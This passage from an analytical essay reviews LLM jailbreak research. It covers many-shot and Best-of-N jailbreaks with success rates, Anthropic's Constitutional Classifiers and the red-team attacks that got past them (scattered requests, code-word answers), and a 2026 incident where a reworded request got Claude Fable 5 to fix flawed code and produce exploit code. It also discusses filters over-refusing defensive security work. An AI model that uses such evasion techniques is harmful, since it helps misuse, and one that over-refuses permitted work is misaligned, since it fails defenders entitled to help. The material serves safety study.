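(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4).

The proof prompts the model with text that the bad part would be likely to write and the good part would not. Each sentence shifts weight toward the bad part, much as each example multiplies the odds in the Bayesian formula. Training that lowers w lengthens the required prompt only logarithmically. With β = 5, at the low end of the paper's estimates for Llama models, cutting w from one in a thousand to one in a million adds about 1.4 sentences.

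Safety training may help the attacker in one respect. The estimated β was about five times higher for a safety-trained Llama 2 model than for the version without that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the training made bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out with the right text.

The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It requires w to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to a behavior that training removes completely. It shows that a prompt eliciting the behavior exists, but an attacker can't sample from the bad part of a commercial model to find it. The experiment used a specially trained copy as a substitute, and about three sentences from it were enough to change how Llama 2 13B responded. But the behavior tested was disagreeableness, which is very different from detailed help with a crime. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence of the answer,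 and real models may not split into two parts that stay distinguishable.

A further result helps explain why invented exchanges are so useful to attackers. In a real conversation, a model's early refusals become part of the text and make later refusals more likely, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them. In a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes both sides of the conversation and includes no refusals.

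### Would a long enough delay be good enough?

All real models limit prompt length, so if training raises the required number of shots beyond what fits in the prompt, the attack fails in practice, whatever the slope. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for models with a fixed limit, and Wolf and colleagues also suggest that limits on prompt length could act as a guardrail.

Limits on prompt length have grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post about the study, models could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some could take in a million or more a year later. If training made an attack need four times as many tokens, a 70,000-token attack would grow to 280,000 tokens and still fit within a million-token limit. Anthropic could lower the limit, but it didn't want to take long prompts away from ordinary users.

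Attackers can also combine many-shot jailbreaking with other methods. When Anil and colleagues added a competing-objectives attack, which tells the model to begin its answer agreeably, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length they tried. A combination like this lowers the intercept that training had raised, so the attacker needs fewer shots. Adding a GCG suffix to each example helped the attack a lot in short prompts but much less in long ones.

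Attackers can also get around a length limit by trying repeatedly. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench many times, randomly changing the capitalization, spelling and letter order. They checked every apparent success by hand and counted any relevant harmful information as a success, even if it was incomplete.

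| Attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One plain request | 0.6% |
| Up to 100 altered versions | 41% |
| Up to 10,000 altered versions | 78% |
| 100-shot prompt alone | 6.3% |

The 100-shot prompt did little alone, but it cut the number of repeated attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 per request to 274. A modest many-shot attack can therefore be useful even when training has made it weak.

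The success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if all requests were equally hard, because some are much harder than others. If they were equally hard, a rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply more than 99% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found that −log(success rate) falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts. They used the first 1,000 attempts to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the pattern is a clean power law, so it would be unwise to extrapolate it to millions of attempts, but the dispute doesn't affect the measured Claude figures.

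As with other repeated attempts, a company may be able to notice the pattern and block the account.

### Are newer Claude models still vulnerable?

The low success rate of the 100-shot prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet might reflect progress since Claude 2.0. Anthropic said in April 2024 that it had already put some defenses in place. But the two studies used different requests and numbers of shots, so comparing them can't show how much resistance to the attack improved or whether training was responsible.

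The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4, released a year later in May 2025, was still vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks and to prefilling.

The evidence on more recent models concerns other attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested iterative refinement, persuasion, fixed templates and TAP, the attack that Hofer and colleagues tried on GPT-5. TAP was the strongest, succeeding in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. These are rates per attempt, so the share of requests that eventually succeed could be considerably higher. The results suggest that newer models resist single attempts fairly well, but they provide little evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples.

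### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A company can also add text to a user's message before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two ways to do this against a 205-shot attack that succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals at the start reduced the rate only to 54%, while adding warnings at the start and end reduced it to 2%. The warnings were a much bigger improvement than training, but the study did not test whether they made the model less useful.

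The position of the added text may explain much of the gap. Chen and colleagues added a single refusal example to a 32-shot attack on Llama 3.1 8B, which succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defense. The success rate fell to 58% with the example at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the real request. The defense remained about as effective against attacks of up to 256 shots. The last example seems to have a lot of influence on in-context learning.

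Chen and colleagues also measured the defense's side effects, which the earlier study had left unresolved. The added example hardly changed the model's scores on tests of general ability, and refusals of harmless questions rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. However, they did not test Claude, and all four attacks they used were older than the defense. An attacker who knew that a refusal would follow the request could write examples that teach the model to ignore that refusal.

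## How much protection comes from training, and how much from filters outside the model?

Anthropic's filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are separate AI systems that check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back. They can block an answer that Claude would have given. With only a warning in the prompt, the answer still depends on the model.

Constitutional classifiers are easily confused with Constitutional AI (CAI). Both methods start from written rules, but CAI uses them to train Claude itself, while constitutional classifiers use them to train a separate filter. The classifier's constitution lists permitted and restricted topics. In the chemical weapons rules, for example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and scaling up production of restricted chemicals is not. Anthropic can rewrite the list without retraining Claude, as it did for its 2026 model Claude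 Fable 5. That model's first biology filter was very broad, so Anthropic described the harmless uses in more detail.

### How the filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic built the first version of the filters. A helpful-only model wrote questions covering the topics on the list, with harmful and harmless answers to each. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and put some inside known jailbreaks, so that the training data included the unusual formats that safety training tends to miss. They then fine-tuned Claude models to classify the examples, adding a lot of ordinary material so that the filters would not block everything.

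One classifier read the user's message. Another read Claude's answer as it appeared and estimated after each token

p(the full answer is harmful | the tokens so far).

The filter stopped the answer if its estimate passed a threshold. It has to predict how an answer will continue because it can't take back text the user has already seen.

A filter that reads only the model's answer helps against attacks such as GCG and many-shot jailbreaking, because the harmful answers these attacks produce usually look harmful without the prompt.

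### What filters add to a trained model

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports two tests, each of which ran the same attacks with the filters off and on. In both, the Claude model already had harmlessness training, so the attacks that succeeded with the filters off are the ones that training failed to stop. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attacks | No harmlessness training | Training only | Training and both filters |
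|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts from paid red teamers | About 16% | About 14% | 0.5% |
| Automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons | Close to 100% by design | 86% | Under 5% |

The second row starts near 100% because the researchers threw out attacks that failed on a helpful-only model. Its 5,681 attacks used techniques that did not appear in the disguised examples used to train the filters.

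Training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the first test, and one in seven in the second. The filters stopped more than nine in ten of the rest. The training figures cover all of Claude's harmlessness training, not just CAI.

Both sets of attacks are unrepresentative of misuse. The red teamers were trying to get past the filters, and they often reworded a question until it looked innocent. That is why even the untrained model gave a sufficiently harmful answer only 16% of the time, and such questions give a trained model little to refuse. Many of the automated attacks combined jailbreaks that people had published because they worked on trained models.

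Training protects much better against undisguised requests. Hughes and colleagues got harmful help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 0.6% of single plain requests. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found a similar split in seven older open models, none of them Claude. Plain harmful requests never worked on those models. But the success rate of one of the attacks by Andriushchenko and colleagues on a Llama 2 model rose from 2% to 58% when the researchers added an ordinary system prompt giving the model a personality.

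That was the largest increase they found, and for some combinations of model and attack the rate fell, in one case from 54% to 2%. Still, a low success rate against a trained model can depend on a setting unrelated to safety.

The version of the filters that the red teamers attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. A later version, used in the chemical weapons test, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The 0.5% in the table comes from the earlier version. The improved method did even better on the same prompts, with a refusal rate of about 1.74%, but no one had designed attacks against it.

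### How the filters held up against people

The paid red teamers were looking for a universal jailbreak, one method that would get detailed answers to all ten of Anthropic's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a success. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with an uncertainty range of about 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

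None of the red teamers' 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the researchers required full detail, the best red teamer got answers to six questions across all their reports combined.

Six out of ten sounds like a lot, but making a weapon takes many steps. If a project had ten steps and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting good instructions for each, the chance of getting all ten would be

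0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%.

The researchers used a similar model, with some credit for partial answers, and called it illustrative. Real steps are not independent, and an attacker who gets most of the instructions may find the rest elsewhere.

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported that further testing had found four universal jailbreaks against a later build of this design, by the same half-detail standard. Red teamers took an average of 27 hours to find one. Some attacks scattered the pieces of a request through harmless text, so the input filter didn't detect it. Others had Claude answer in code words or riddles that looked harmless to the output filter, because it checked answers without the questions.

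Attacks like these can make the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's fix was an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question. To save money, the company put a cheaper filter in front of it to decide which conversations it should check. In the final version, that first filter is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activity while it writes. The probe doesn't change Claude's weights, so it is still separate from Claude's training.

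The table counts serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got usable answers to more than five questions out of eight.

| Filter system | Serious vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
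| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are clearer than the gain in security. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models. The researchers thought this mattered little, at least when comparing the first two systems, because they assumed that the whole product's resistance to attack depends mainly on the strength of the filter, and so less on the model's own training.

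No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of searching. The paid red teamers also hadn't found one that extracted full detail from the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty program found one with a lot of effort and automated tools, so one group's failure to find such an attack is only modest evidence that none exists.

### One model with two levels of protection

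In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of security partners with the cybersecurity filters lifted. When a filter catches a request to Fable 5, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic evidently didn't think training alone was enough for a public release.

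Most of the launch results are for the model with its filters on, and they depend heavily on how hard the tester tried. When testers measured Fable 5's hacking ability without attempting evasion, it made no progress because the filters blocked it. An outside company sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

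The results under sustained attack were good but less absolute. In one internal test, an automated attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever Fable 5 blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models. Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks, though there may have been some it did not see.

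A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing.

There is less public evidence about the model without its filters. An automated assessment of Mythos 5 found a low level of bad behavior, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The score covered cooperation with misuse, but also other behavior such as deception, so it can't be converted into a jailbreak success rate.

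The filters were also much broader than before. They intervened in up to 5% of sessions, compared with 0.05% of queries for the filter system that Anthropic tested in December 2025. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and the new filters covered more topics. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had made the new filters stricter than it would like.

### Which layer failed in June 2026?

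Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both down for everyone.

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave the models code containing security flaws, some already public and some planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and in several manual steps they turned the output into scripts for testing the repairs.

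Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the incident look slightly worse, reporting that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic added that every other model it tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the incident, and Moussouris was campaigning to have the controls lifted, but their accounts agree on the main point, that a differently worded request got through.

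The first refusal probably came from a filter. Moussouris writes that the researchers also asked Mythos and Opus for the security review, but she mentions a refusal only from Fable 5. If the Mythos model was Mythos 5, it was the same model as Fable 5 without the cybersecurity filters, so training alone would not have produced the refusal. This is uncertain because she never says outright that Mythos complied.

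The second request got past both layers, which is a failure only if they were supposed to stop it. In a list published in July, Anthropic classes fixing simple or already known flaws as harmless work that the filters should allow. By that standard, the filter's mistake was arguably the first refusal. But the list appeared after the dispute, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic intended in June.

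The exploit code is harder to excuse, because Anthropic says in the same document that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, and neither the filter nor the model's training did so here. The known harm was small, since weaker models could write the same code.

Anthropic repaired the filter by training a new classifier on the behavior in the report, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also reports that US government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

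The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is weak evidence about new ones. Blocking may not give much protection even against this technique, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help.

The new filter also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris warned in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that this has happened, while attackers can use other models. The extra false alarms support her claim about defenders. Her claim that the restrictions do nothing to slow attackers is strongest for flaws that other models can find, and weaker for any that only a Mythos-class model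 could find.

### What is left for training to do

Anthropic presents training as one defense alongside classifiers, access controls and later monitoring of how people use the model. It also keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks that unfold over many requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company wrote that perfect resistance is probably not possible at present and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to make such an attack require substantial resources and to notice it quickly.

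Anthropic says in Claude's 2026 constitution that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse. Anthropic uses the document in several stages of training, including when Claude writes and ranks example answers. A model trained with that understanding can give people the benefit of the doubt more often, which makes it more useful but also more reliant on the other safeguards.

Combining training and filters helps most when they fail on different attacks. The tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* added filters to a model that already had harmlessness training, so they don't show how well the filters would work on a helpful-only model. The filters would probably have stopped some of the attacks that training stopped. But the code-word attacks required Claude to help disguise its answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests training models to resist such requests, which would make filtering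 easier.

Training also covers topics that have no filter. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, for example, are not meant to catch scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the topics the cybersecurity classifiers leave out, but where no classifier applies, the model itself has to refuse.

The other advantage of training is that it stays with the weights. Someone who stole them could run the model without Anthropic's external filters but would still face its trained refusals. A capable thief could soon remove those refusals, since researchers already know how to do this with open models, as Dineen and colleagues' starting model shows.
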